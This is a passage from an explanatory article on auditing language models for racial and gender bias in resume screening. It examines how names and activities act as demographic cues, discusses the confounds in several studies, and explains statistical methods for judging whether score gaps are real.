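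Counting only Black and White people, a person with the surname Brown has about a 62% chance of being White, so the first name has to strengthen the signal. Benjamin would raise that chance to 90% only if it were about 5.6 times as common among White people as among Black people. A tester could check this in the new Census tables, but choosing a different surname would be simpler.

A weak cue tends to hide bias. Suppose a model gave applicants it was certain were White 5 points more than applicants it was certain were Black, with scores in proportion to the probability in between. If it went by the surname alone, a resume from someone named Brown would have an advantage of only about 3 points over one from an applicant it was certain was Black. If Benjamin Brown is typical of FAIRE's White names, some of the near-zero gaps between its White and Black names may be too small for this reason.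 (A model might also treat any familiar English name as White, in which case there would be little dilution.)

Eniola Yeboah, the Black example, has a different weakness because it may suggest foreign origin as well as race. Eniola is a Yoruba name from Nigeria, used for both men and women, and Yeboah is an Akan surname from Ghana. Someone who recognised them would probably think of a West African immigrant or a child of immigrants, and might find the combination unusual. Most Black Americans don't have recent African origins. If a model scored this resume lower, the tester couldn't tell whether it was responding to race, foreign origin or an unfamiliar name. The same problem would apply to the 0.29-point gap between White and Black names in Llama's scores, even if a rerun confirmed it.

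Aponi Acothley, the Native American example, can't have come from the linked file. The city's file includes a first name only if at least ten girls in New York received it, and the Social Security counts reproduced in Baby Names Yay's *APONI* show no more than seven girls given the name nationwide in any year from 2011 to 2021. Aponi derives from a Blackfoot word for butterfly, but baby-name websites have made it available to parents with no Native American connection.

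Names like Aponi Acothley are also not typical of Native Americans. Most Blackfeet now give their children American names at birth, according to Montana Naturalist's *What's in a Name?* Its author was named Rosalyn and received a Blackfeet name from her grandmother as a young child. A test with Aponi Acothley might show how a model responds to a conspicuously Native American name, but it would reveal little about how the model treats a Native American applicant called Rosalyn.

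### What else a name signals

Even better-chosen names signal more than race and gender. Morla and colleagues asked ten volunteers to rate the 30 names in their study with no resume attached. The volunteers identified the intended race every time and the intended gender 97.3% of the time, but they also inferred other things from the names.

| Rating | White names | Black names | Hispanic names |
|---|---|---|---|
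| Read as lower class | 0% | 56% | Not reported |
| Read as foreign-born | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Familiarity, out of 5 | 3.95 | 3.01 | 3.95 |
| Ease of pronunciation, out of 5 | 4.60 | 4.89 | 4.74 |

The panel was only ten people recruited by the researchers, so it was small and unrepresentative, but the differences in perceived class and origin are very large. Changing Emily Walsh to Lakisha Washington therefore also changes the applicant's apparent class, and changing it to Maria Rodriguez also changes her apparent birthplace. The sociologist S. Michael Gaddis, whom Morla and colleagues cite, had raised the problem of class with the names in the 2004 study.

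Models make similar inferences to varying degrees. Morla and colleagues put the same questions to four models, and all four identified the intended race in every rating. One model rated 93% of the Black names as lower class, while Qwen rated none that way. The same names can therefore signal class strongly to one model and not at all to another, which is a reason to collect ratings from the model under test as well as from people.

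Names also signal age. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had small models choose which of two first names better fitted a sentence, using popular names from the 1980s and the 2010s. Apart from the order of the two names, gender influenced the choice most, followed by age, popularity and race. Some of the age effect is correct inference, because one sentence was about a 45th birthday and another about a 20th high school reunion. Still, the results show that models can tell older names from newer ones, and that a test for racial bias that doesn't match names on age and popularity could pick up effects at least as large as that of race.

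Names can also signal religion or ancestry. Morla and colleagues' list of Black names includes Aisha and Jamal, which are common among Muslims in many countries. Their list of White names includes Sullivan and O'Brien, which suggest Irish ancestry. A tester interested in race might not think to match names on religion or ancestry.

### What testers can do about it

Using many names averages out the quirks of individual names, such as a resemblance to a celebrity's, but doesn't remove anything that most names in the group have in common. If a model associates most of the Black names with a lower social class, an average over 40 of them will include the class effect, just as an average over five would.

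Ratings help testers decide which explanations to check. In Morla and colleagues' hiring test, White men's names scored lowest in the differences the researchers considered reliable. Pronunciation was a possible reason, since White men's names were rated harder to pronounce than average, and Geoffrey Schroeder was rated the hardest of all. When the researchers removed everyone named Schroeder, White men's names still scored lowest in three of the four sets of results, and the effect grew in two. They call this weak evidence against the pronunciation explanation, which seems right because the check covered only one surname.

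A more direct solution is to pick Black and White names that raters place in the same social class and see whether the score gap remains. Morla and colleagues' ratings suggest that this is feasible, because 44% of the ratings of Black names did not put them in a lower class. But the matched names may also be less recognisably Black, so a smaller gap could mean either that class explained part of the original result or that the names signalled race less clearly. Rating the matched names for both race and class would help to separate these explanations.

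Whether a test should match names on class depends on the question, as Leavitt argued about holding other traits equal. An employer worried about how a tool treats applicants with distinctively Black names might reasonably want to let class vary with race.

A model may also recognise a class signal without acting on it. Abdullah X asked eight models to divide 100 probability points among possible levels of school and university prestige for each Chilean surname. Seven gave elite surnames clearly more high-status points than common ones, by 7 to 62 points. But when the models scored otherwise identical candidates for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid, the score difference between elite and common surnames was negligible (within a tenth of a standard deviation) in five models. In the other three, the estimate was either too imprecise to rule out a larger difference or close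 to that limit. The result may not carry over to US names, but it shows that a perceived class difference is only a possible explanation for a score gap until someone tests its effect on scores.

The most cautious approach is to describe the result as the effect of the names. Morla and colleagues attribute their score differences to everything the names convey. They do not interpret any result for Hispanic names as an effect of race, because nearly all their raters thought those applicants were foreign-born. FAIRE could likewise report how a model scored resumes with names like Eniola Yeboah, and leave open whether the model would treat a Black applicant named Benjamin Brown the same way.

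## What happens when activities carry the cue instead of names?

A name-swap test can't detect bias in a hiring process that removes names before scoring. Clubs, volunteering, languages and hobbies usually stay on the resume, and many real applicants list them, so some testers use these as cues to race or gender instead.

Deleting names also removes less information than it seems to. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns, titles and colleges from applications, but race and gender remained predictable from the redacted text. They point out that an earlier job can be strongly associated with one gender, and a dialect with one ethnic group.

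Even ordinary word choices can reveal an applicant's gender. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had five models write resumes from 30 anonymous profiles of German job seekers, each paired with 40 different names. They then removed the names and replaced gendered job titles with neutral ones. A simple classifier using only word frequencies could still reliably separate the resumes written for men's names from those written for women's, because the models had chosen slightly different neutral words. The wording differed much less between German and Turkish names. Many applicants now use AI to write their resumes, so a resume may carry a gender cue that the applicant never chose to include.

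### How testers write the cues

One approach is to write the activities from local knowledge, as Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) did for Singapore in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, using public information about community activities. In their resumes, a Malay man might practise silat, a martial art, and help with crowd control at Friday prayers. An Indian woman might perform Bharatanatyam, a classical dance. Local readers recognise such cues easily, but a tester in another country would have to write new ones.

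In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a model generate the activities. They told the model it was a professional of a particular race and gender, and asked it to add awards, mentoring and clubs that reflected that identity. This method is quick, but it doesn't control how impressive the activities are. For the same product manager's resume, the model made Latoya Williams a member of Stanford's Black students' association and Heather Williams the co-founder of a club for women in technology. Founding a club suggests more initiative than joining one, so a gap between their scores might not be due to race.

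Seshadri and colleagues also measured how often a resume near the top of a search ranking dropped out when they changed the applicant's race. Adding activities to the names raised that rate by 16.4 percentage points for changes from White to Black, and by 2.9 points for changes from Black to White. The difference looks like bias against Black applicants, but it could also come from the activities themselves because their content is so uneven.

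A tester can avoid uneven content by using a fixed template and changing only the group's name. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used templates such as an emerging-leader award from a national association for professionals of the group. The nine models tested could choose between two equally qualified candidates or decline to choose. When candidates' names signaled race and gender, the models picked candidates from each group over equally qualified rivals in 10% to 12% of pairs. When the templates named the group explicitly, the models generally declined less often. They picked Black men, Black women and White women in 22% to 25% of pairs, but White men in 14%.

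Such a template can mean different things for different groups even when the wording is the same. Awards for Black professionals and for women are common, while most readers would find an award for White men odd. The models may have been reacting to the award as much as to the group.

### Why the resumes are no longer equal

A name can signal class or origin as well as race, but unlike many activities, it isn't a qualification. A team captain has some experience of leading people, and a member of a robotics club probably knows something about machines. Listing an activity also makes the resume longer, and the activity may be more or less unusual than the one used for another group.

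Write $g_A$ for the effect of the group that activity A signals, and $c_A$ for the effect of everything else about the line. The score gap between two groups is then

$$\bar{s}(A) - \bar{s}(B) = (g_A - g_B) + (c_A - c_B).$$

When activities carry the cue, the difference in scores combines the effect of the race or gender they signal, which the tester wants to measure, with the effect of whatever else they say about the applicant. The second effect is often not zero, and it can be larger than the first.

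In FAIRE's activity edit, for example, a line about supporting White students may read as a political statement, because universities and charities run many programmes for Black students and hardly any for White students. The everyday counterpart of "supporting Black students" is "supporting students". A model that marks down the line about White students may be responding to its political meaning, as many recruiters would.

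There are two obvious ways to write the White version of the resume, but neither gives an exact match. The tester can leave it unmarked, which makes it shorter and less specific, or use activities that are popular among White people without mentioning race. Tan and colleagues gave their "Caucasian" applicants activities such as rugby, sailing and horse riding, which suggest wealth as well as ethnicity.

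### The Singapore test

Tan and colleagues started from 100 job advertisements in Singapore, five for each of 20 occupations, and left out any that asked for a particular ethnicity or language. A model wrote one base resume per job, with deliberate weaknesses such as slightly too little experience, so that scores had room to rise. They then added a section listing languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, with five versions for men and five for women in each of four ethnic groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian). Each job therefore had 40 variants plus the base resume, for a total of 4,100 resumes.

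The researchers first checked whether models could infer an applicant's ethnicity and gender. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a group's members the model identifies with how often it is right when it names that group. A perfect score is 1. Across the models tested, F1 ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender.

To find out which cues mattered, they removed them one type at a time. These are the results for Google's Gemini 3 Flash:

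| Cues left on the resume | Ethnicity F1 | Gender F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Languages, activities, volunteering, hobbies | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Languages, activities | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.47 |
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |

Languages alone were enough to identify ethnicity, while gender depended on activities, volunteering and hobbies combined. But languages were always removed last. Chen and Xiao object that this order never tests the other cues without languages, so it can't show whether deleting the language line would prevent ethnicity from being inferred.

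People recognised the cues too. In a check with 32 working professionals in Singapore, 29 of them Chinese, nobody mistook one ethnicity for another once all the cues were visible, though they sometimes said they couldn't tell. They rated 89% of the resumes as realistic.

#### Which groups did better

Tan and colleagues then tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, in two settings. In the first, each model compared a resume with the added section to the same resume without it, in both orders. A win counted as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. In the second, each model scored every resume from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group had a resume with the highest score for the job.

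On average, every group's version beat the resume without the section, as expected if extra material helps a resume. The Chinese versions won most often, followed by the Caucasian versions and then the Malay and Indian versions, which were close together. Averaged across models, the best and worst of the eight combinations of ethnicity and gender were about 6.5 percentage points apart.

The scores showed a similar pattern. Chinese men had the best average rank and Malay women the worst. Men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups, whereas in the direct comparisons women ranked above men among Malay and Indian applicants. The ranks make the differences look larger than they were. Most groups' average scores were within 2% of the model's overall average, and the best and worst groups' rates of reaching the top score differed by about 6 percentage points. Since each group reached the top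 score in only about 30% of jobs, a one-point difference in score could decide which groups did.

Asking the models to explain their choices didn't reliably narrow the gaps. The models ranked the groups fairly consistently, far more so than chance would produce, which rules out noise as the main explanation. But all 18 models were given the same resume lines, so they could agree because they all scored the same skills highly.

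#### Were the activities equally impressive?

Tan and colleagues treat the added material as irrelevant to the jobs, though they accept that something like a robotics club might signal a useful skill. Their published lists for each group differ more systematically in how many activities come with a title or rank, such as captain, president or sergeant. The table below shows that number for each group, next to the group's average win rate in the direct comparisons, weighted over all 100 jobs.

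| Group | Win rate | Activities with a title or rank, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 63% | 7 |
| Caucasian | 60% | 3 |
| Malay | 59% | 0 |
| Indian | 58% | 1 |

The order is almost the same. Many recruiters treat a captaincy or a presidency as evidence of leadership, and a model may well do the same. All ten versions for the Caucasian applicants also list three languages, while 28 of the 30 versions for the other groups list only two. Content is therefore a serious alternative to ethnicity as an explanation for the result, though none of this proves it.

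In one check, the researchers split the jobs into male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations, and found much the same order in each. This makes it less likely that activities such as robotics clubs helped only in engineering jobs. The check doesn't help with leadership titles, because leadership is useful in most jobs.

The second check, which is much better, kept only the language line and repeated the direct comparisons for 98 jobs with four of the smaller models. The Chinese version still had the highest win rate in all four, so titles can't be the whole explanation. Its lead over the worst-performing group ranged from 0.8 points in Mistral Small 3.2 to 13.3 points in GPT-5-mini.

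Even here the resumes aren't quite equal. About 74% of Singapore's residents are Chinese, so Mandarin could help with customers and colleagues in jobs whose advertisements don't mention it. A model that gives credit for Mandarin for this reason would score Chinese applicants higher without favouring them as a group. The effect on Malay and Indian applicants would be the same either way, so whether an employer should accept this advantage is a separate question.

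The researchers also checked whether longer resumes did better. Length had an average correlation of −0.02 with win rate and −0.11 with score, so it seems to have mattered little. However, they appear to have measured the length of whole resumes. If so, most of the variation in length probably comes from the 100 base resumes and not from the added section.

Another check tested whether the scoring prompt's instruction to "use the full range and be precise" had led models to score identical candidates differently. Four models repeated the scoring without that instruction, then again with an instruction to give identical candidates identical scores. The average gap between the best and worst groups barely changed, going from 6.7 points under the original prompt to 6.4 without the instruction and 6.1 with the new one. The ranking of the groups was less stable. Under the original prompt, two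 of these four models had put a Caucasian group last.

The cues were also conspicuous, and often four of them pointed to the same group. Tan and colleagues say the results measure how vulnerable models are to such cues, and may not hold for the subtler ones on real resumes. The language-only test partly addresses this, since a single line is a weaker cue, but they didn't vary cue strength systematically.

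### What changes with equal languages and weaker cues

Chen and Xiao did vary it. All 620 of their Sydney resumes carry the same language line, English at a professional level, so only the rest of the added section can signal a background. For each of the 20 base resumes and five backgrounds, they wrote cues at three strengths: explicit, community-related and subtle. Each combination had two independently written versions, so that a result wouldn't depend on one choice of words. A neutral version of each base resume completes the set:

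$$20 \times (1 + 5 \times 3 \times 2) = 620.$$

The researchers then asked nine models to name the applicant's background or answer that they couldn't tell. The models named the intended background 75.7% of the time on average. This shows that deleting the language line would not stop a model from inferring ethnicity, which the Singapore test did not establish.

All nine models identified the group correctly every time when the cues were explicit. With subtle cues, accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% depending on the model. A test that used only explicit cues would have shown no difference between the models. The models also tended to name a specific group when the cues were subtle, so the least accurate ones must often have named the wrong group.

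The effect on hiring decisions was much harder to find. A disparity appeared when the models had to choose between a minority candidate and an Anglo one, but not when they could declare a tie. In the forced choices, the minority selection rate was 0.39 times the Anglo rate, so the minority candidate won about 28% of the comparisons if each had one winner. The models mostly picked whichever candidate was presented first. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared one at least 94% of the time, even when comparing a resume with the added section to one without it.

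Other measures also showed little. Most models shortlisted everyone, and any common difference in scores was below 0.13 points. Chen and Xiao also calculated how often each group reached the top score, a measure also used in the Singapore test, but the confidence intervals were very wide and the order of the groups changed from model to model.

Tan and colleagues allowed ties and averaged over both orders, so forced choice does not explain the Singapore results. The two tests differ in other ways that could explain the disagreement. Chen and Xiao kept languages equal, which removed the only cue that made a difference by itself in Singapore. They also used only moderate-sized open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their candidates met every mandatory requirement, while those in Singapore had deliberate weaknesses, and a small preference may affect a borderline applicant more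 than a clearly qualified one. Nobody has yet tested these explanations by running both sets of resumes through the same models.

### Different cues for the same group

Activities and names may signal more than group membership, so a test's result may depend on which one it uses. In FAIRE, GPT-4o raised its scores for Asian activities but hardly at all for Asian names. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test outside hiring, points the same way. The researchers sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice, and signalled that the user was Black or White in four ways: a first name, an explicit label, earlier conversations with a real person from the group, or African American English.

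For each request, the researchers measured how far each cue moved the model's answer from the one it gave without a cue. They then calculated how strongly these changes correlated between cues, with 1 meaning that two cues moved the answers in the same pattern. The correlation was about 0.99 between different lists of Black names, even though the lists shared few names. It was about 0.84 between names and explicit labels, and only about 0.49 between dialect and the other cues. A tester can therefore probably swap one list of names for another without changing the result, but may get a different result with another kind of cue.

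They also found that Black and White versions of the same cue moved the answers almost identically (0.98), while different cues for the same group moved them less similarly (0.66). The first figure is less striking than it looks because both versions share the effect of adding any cue at all, as FAIRE's edited resumes did.

The direct comparisons between Black and White users avoid most of this problem, but their results also depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, results favoured Black users with at least one cue and White users with another, and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. In 32% of cases, a tester using only one cue would have found a racial gap in a different direction from the one most cues showed. For the gender gap, the figure was 23%.

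Some of these reversals involve small gaps, because with millions of requests even tiny differences are statistically detectable. Dialect and earlier conversations caused most of the disagreement. The dialect cue has no exact White counterpart, so the researchers compared it with standard English. None of the requests contained a resume, and none of the cues was a club or hobby. Still, the results are a good reason to report names and activities separately, as Wen and colleagues did, rather than average them into one figure for race.

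### Inferring a trait and acting on it

A model that can identify an applicant's ethnicity doesn't necessarily use it when scoring the resume. The inference tests require the model to name a group, which a hiring prompt normally wouldn't. Tan and colleagues also told the models to guess "based on stereotypes" and gave an example in which rugby, Italian and Spanish indicate a Caucasian man. That example resembles one of their test profiles, a rugby captain who speaks French and Spanish. The near-perfect F1 scores therefore show that a model can infer ethnicity when told to guess, but they don't show whether it does so while reading applications.

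The Sydney results show most clearly that a model can identify an applicant's background without scoring the applicant much differently. With explicit cues, all nine models could identify the background every time, but the common effect on scores was negligible. Abdullah X found something similar with Chilean surnames. Most models recognised the surnames' social status, but it didn't change their scores much.

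A model's answers can also change with a user's dialect even when the model doesn't infer the user's race. Tonneau and colleagues asked their models to infer race from the same requests. OLMo 2, a small open model, never inferred from African American English that a user was Black, but its answers changed more in response to the dialect than those of the other two models. It was probably reacting directly to the grammar and vocabulary. A Black user who writes in this dialect would still experience the difference.

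The researchers estimated how three things affected the models' answers: the race the cue was meant to signal, the race the model inferred, and the reading level of the text. Inferred race had a clear effect in seven of the nine combinations of model and task, and in those seven its effect was consistently larger than that of the intended race. Reading level had a clear effect in all nine. These are only correlations, and a model's answer to a direct question about race may not reflect how it reached its advice. But they suggest that a model that infers a Black applicant is White may treat them as White, and that effects of writing style can be mistaken for effects of race.

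A tester can apply the same method to resumes by asking the model, in a separate conversation, which group each applicant seems to belong to and comparing the answers with the scores. If the score gap appears only when the model identifies the group, bias against the group becomes more plausible, though an activity that makes the group obvious may also be more impressive. If the gap is just as large when the model doesn't identify the group, the content or wording of the activity is the more likely cause. An employer therefore still has to test the scores, whether or not the model can infer ethnicity from redacted resumes.

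## When is a score gap more than noise?

A paired t-test, like the one used on FAIRE's averages, is suited to scores. For yes-or-no decisions, the usual choice is McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs in which the two versions of a resume get different decisions.

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 pairs. In 40 of them the model says yes only to the version with cue A, in 20 only to the version with cue B, and in the other 940 it treats both versions alike. The gap is (40 − 20) / 1,000, or 2 percentage points. If the cue made no difference, each of the 60 split pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Writing $b$ and $c$ for the two counts, the test statistic is

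$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(|40-20|-1)^2}{60} \approx 6.0,$$

which gives a p-value of about 0.014. (Subtracting 1 is a small correction for the fact that counts are whole numbers.)

The same 2-point gap can be much weaker evidence. If the split pairs had been 200 against 180, the statistic would be 0.95 and the p-value 0.33. Without the pairing, callback rates of 52% and 50% in two unrelated groups of 1,000 applicants each would give a p-value of 0.37.

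A permutation test works for scores or decisions and makes fewer assumptions than a t-test. The tester randomly swaps the cue labels within each resume, recalculates the average gap, and repeats this many times to see how often the result is at least as large as the observed gap. The four invented resumes at the start had differences of +3, −1, +4 and +2. Of the 16 possible ways to swap their labels, four give an average gap of 2 points or more in either direction, so the p-value is 0.25. With only four resumes, the p-value can't fall below 2/16, however large the gap.

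### Repeated scores are not independent

All these tests assume that each pair adds independent evidence. Running the same resume many times breaks this assumption, because whatever is unusual about that resume affects every run.

Suppose a tester scores 20 resumes 50 times with each cue, which gives 1,000 differences. The true effect of the cue varies between resumes with a standard deviation of 3 points ($\sigma_r$), and randomness between runs adds another 4 points ($\sigma_e$). With $n$ resumes and $m$ runs of each, the standard error of the average gap is

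$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_r^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{nm}} = \sqrt{\frac{9}{20} + \frac{16}{1000}} \approx 0.68.$$

Treating the 1,000 differences as independent would give a standard error of 0.16. A 1-point gap would then seem to be more than six standard errors from zero, when it is about one and a half. Doubling the number of runs would barely reduce the standard error, but doubling the number of resumes would cut it to 0.48.

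Statisticians call observations that share a source a cluster. The simplest way to account for clusters is to average the differences within each resume and treat each average as one observation. A tester can also use a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws whole clusters and recalculates the gap each time. If several resumes answer the same job posting, the posting is the cluster, which is why Gao and colleagues redrew postings rather than pairs.

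*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that correcting for clustering tripled the standard errors on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

Names form clusters too, and they cut across the resumes, since each name appears on many resumes and each resume carries many names. A random-effects model can handle both:

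$$s_{ijr} = \mu + \beta g_j + u_i + v_j + \varepsilon_{ijr}.$$

Here $s_{ijr}$ is the score of resume $i$ with name $j$ in run $r$, and $\mu$ is the overall level. Name $j$ belongs to group $g_j$, coded 0 or 1, so $\beta$ is the gap between groups. The terms $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the effects of individual resumes and names, and $\varepsilon_{ijr}$ is the remaining noise. If the cue's effect also varies between resumes, as in the example above, the model needs another term.

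With few names, $v_j$ can account for most of the uncertainty. If individual names shift scores with a standard deviation of 2 points and each group has five names, the names alone contribute a standard error of $\sqrt{4/5 + 4/5} \approx 1.3$ points, no matter how many resumes the tester uses. With 40 names per group, this standard error falls to about 0.45 points. A tester interested only in those particular names can leave it out, but then the result doesn't extend to other names.

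Many testers try to avoid noise between runs by setting the model's temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. Miller advises against this unless zero is the setting they want to study. Suppose a model accepts a resume 55% of the time under one name and 45% of the time under another. At temperature zero it would always accept the first and reject the second, which exaggerates the gap. If the rates were 95% and 60%, it would accept both and the gap would disappear. Even at zero, Morla and colleagues got two different decisions from three identical requests to a small open model.

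### Many tests at once

At a 5% significance threshold, a test has a one-in-20 chance of a false alarm when there is no real gap. A tester who makes five group comparisons in each of ten occupations runs 50 tests, and if there are no real gaps, an average of 2.5 tests will still be significant. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or 92%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, so with 50 tests a result is significant only if its p-value is below 0.001. This keeps the probability of even one false alarm at 5% or less, but it can miss real effects. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the $k$-th with a limit of $0.05 \times k/50$, and accepts every result up to the last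 one that falls below its limit. Suppose the smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0015, 0.0028 and 0.012, and all the others are above their limits. The first four limits are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004, so the tester accepts three results with Benjamini-Hochberg but only one with Bonferroni.

FAIRE runs 70 tests, so a Bonferroni correction would lower its significance threshold to about 0.0007. The rise in GPT-4o's scores for Asian activities would easily meet that threshold, but the fall in Llama's scores for Black activities, with a p-value of 0.004, would no longer be significant.

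The number of results that remain significant also depends on which tests the correction covers. Morla and colleagues changed which tests they included after noticing that their original plan counted overlapping data twice. Four of their results remained significant after the change. Six would have under the original plan, and three under a stricter method. They reported all three counts, so readers can judge how much the choice mattered.

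### Placebo changes and planted disparities

Standard error formulas rely on assumptions about the noise, but a placebo change measures it directly. The tester swaps one White man's name for another and analyzes the results in the same way as the real comparison. In the McNemar example, 6% of decisions changed with the cue. If 6% also change when one White man's name replaces another, that rate of change is ordinary instability, and only the 40-to-20 imbalance in the direction of the changes is evidence of bias.

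An even simpler check is to run identical inputs twice. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing evaluation results, warns that one model's scores can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models. In their audit, Yashwant and colleagues got a borderline warning for the neutral baseline, which carried no demographic cue. A measure that raises a warning on such a baseline needs a higher threshold before anyone uses it to detect bias.

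A score gap has to be compared with the gap that noise alone would produce in the same measurement. In an earlier draft, Morla and colleagues divided the difference between the highest and lowest scores among six groups by the difference between two runs of the same input. The ratio was about 2.4, which they read as a substantial disparity. But if noise is normally distributed, the highest and lowest of six random draws are on average about 2.25 times as far apart as two draws, so nearly all of the apparent disparity came from comparing six scores with two.

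Testers can also plant a disparity to check whether an analysis misses real bias. For example, they can subtract 2 points from every score in one group and check that the reported gap grows by about 2 points. This tests only the calculations. To test the whole procedure, they can remove a real qualification from one group's resumes and see whether a gap appears. Small planted gaps are the most informative because they are harder to detect. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) reliably recovered the larger gaps they planted in rankings but not the smallest ones.

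### What a non-significant result can show

Before running a test, the tester can calculate the smallest gap the test is likely to detect. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors. In the McNemar example, the standard error is $\sqrt{60}/1000$, or 0.77 percentage points, so the test can reliably detect only gaps of about 2.2 points or more. Detecting a gap half that size would take four times as many pairs.

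Morla and colleagues simulated their test to see how small a shift in scores it could detect. With 24 candidate profiles, each run twice, it had a 98% chance of detecting a shift of 0.8 standard deviations of the noise between runs, but only a 66% chance of detecting a shift of 0.5. Detecting the smaller shift reliably would take about 50 profiles run twice or 36 run three times.

A non-significant result therefore doesn't show that a gap is small. An equivalence test can. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest gap that would be too small to matter, and then tests whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. At the 5% level, the test succeeds when the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. Here are three invented audits with the same gap and a margin of 1 point:

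| Standard error | Gap | p-value for a difference | 90% interval | Inside ±1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.84 | −2.17 to 2.77 | No |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.13 | −0.03 to 0.63 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.003 | 0.14 to 0.46 | Yes |

The audit with the highest p-value is the least reassuring, because its data are compatible with a gap of more than 2 points. The most precise audit finds a statistically significant gap and also shows that the gap is smaller than the 1-point margin. Whether 1 point is a sensible margin depends on how the employer uses the scores. The tester has to set the margin in advance, because almost any result passes if the margin is wide enough.

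### When the average hides the effect

Two groups can have the same average score and still be interviewed at different rates. Suppose both average 70 and the scores are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 5 for one group and 10 for the other. If the employer interviews everyone above 80, it interviews 2% of the first group and 16% of the second. If the cutoff is 60, it interviews 98% of the first group and 84% of the second.

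In *JobFair*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested for both a gap in average outcomes, which they called Level bias, and a gap in their variance, which they called Spread bias. They took 300 anonymised resumes, 100 each from healthcare, finance and construction, and made three versions of each, one with the line "Gender: Male", one with "Gender: Female" and one with neither. Ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, scored every version from 0 to 10. Wang and colleagues then ranked the three versions of each resume by score, with ties sharing a rank, and ran permutation tests. Because they ran 100 tests, they required a p-value below 0.0005.

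Wang and colleagues found that seven of the ten models ranked men's versions significantly lower in at least one industry. The disadvantage was greatest in healthcare, the industry with the largest share of women. The researchers also cut the resumes to roughly 10%, 40% and 60% of their content to check whether the models were using gender to guess at missing information. For eight models, the gap didn't depend significantly on resume length, which suggests those models weren't using gender this way.

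No model showed significant Spread bias (every p-value was above 0.09). This is weak evidence that the spreads were equal, because it comes from non-significant results rather than equivalence tests. Ranks from 1 to 3 are also a poor measure of how widely scores vary. When Wang and colleagues tested the scores themselves, neither kind of bias was significant in any model, which they suggest is because scores vary much more than ranks. A fully paired test, which removes differences in quality between resumes, might have found a gap in the scores too.

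Comparing spreads also misses effects that cancel out. Here is an invented test in which a model favours men for engineering jobs and women for nursing jobs, with individual differences that have a standard deviation of 10 points within each occupation:

| Occupation | Resumes | Gap, men minus women | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 200 | +4.0 | 0.7 | below 0.001 |
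| Nursing | 200 | −3.6 | 0.7 | below 0.001 |
| Both | 400 | +0.2 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

The model strongly favours one gender in each occupation, but these gaps cancel out, so the overall gap would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 1.5 points. Gender gaps also cancelled out across the employers that Kline and colleagues tested.

Testing every occupation separately brings back the problem of false alarms. One solution is to run a single test of whether the gap differs between occupations, and to look at individual occupations only if it does. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024) instead ran a permutation test for each occupation and combined the p-values by Fisher's method. This can detect a strong effect in a few occupations even when the average is zero, but it doesn't identify which ones.

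### When the model can't judge resumes

A model that gives every resume 85 out of 100 would show no gap in any occupation and pass any equivalence test, but it would be useless for hiring. Webster calls this the "Illusion of Neutrality", and he designed *Fairness Is Not Enough* to test for both bias and competence. The audit covered 13 versions of eight chatbots available to free users in mid-2025, so it doesn't describe current models.

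For the bias test, Webster wrote one resume for each of three jobs: a strong one for a finance director, a moderate one for a human resources (HR) manager and a weak one for a senior fraud-prevention executive. Three recruiters gave them average scores of 76, 55 and 33. Each chatbot rated every resume from 1 to 100 under 18 names that signalled Black, Hispanic or White men and women, and also with no name. It rated each named version three times, in a new conversation each time.

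The results had no common direction. The fast version of Gemini scored the weak resume 8 to 24 points lower with a name than without one, whichever group the name signalled, and five of the six differences remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. The fast version of Mistral's Le Chat scored the HR resume about 6 points lower with White men's names. That gap was 6.9 standard deviations on Webster's standardised measure, but the figure was so large mainly because the chatbot's scores hardly varied.

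These comparisons share FAIRE's weakness of using a nameless resume as the reference. They also used only one resume per job, and scoring the same resume repeatedly can't show whether the results hold for other finance or HR resumes. At least one analysis used 108 scores of a single resume and apparently treated repeated scores for the same name as independent.

To test competence, Webster submitted each nameless resume for all three jobs and calculated how much of the variation in scores depended on whether the resume matched the job. The share ranged from 79% for the fast version of ChatGPT to zero for the fast version of Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. For the HR job, they gave these scores:

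| Resume | ChatGPT, fast | Grok, fast |
|---|---|---|
| HR | 83 | 92 |
| Fraud prevention | 61 | 92 |
| Finance | 24 | 89 |

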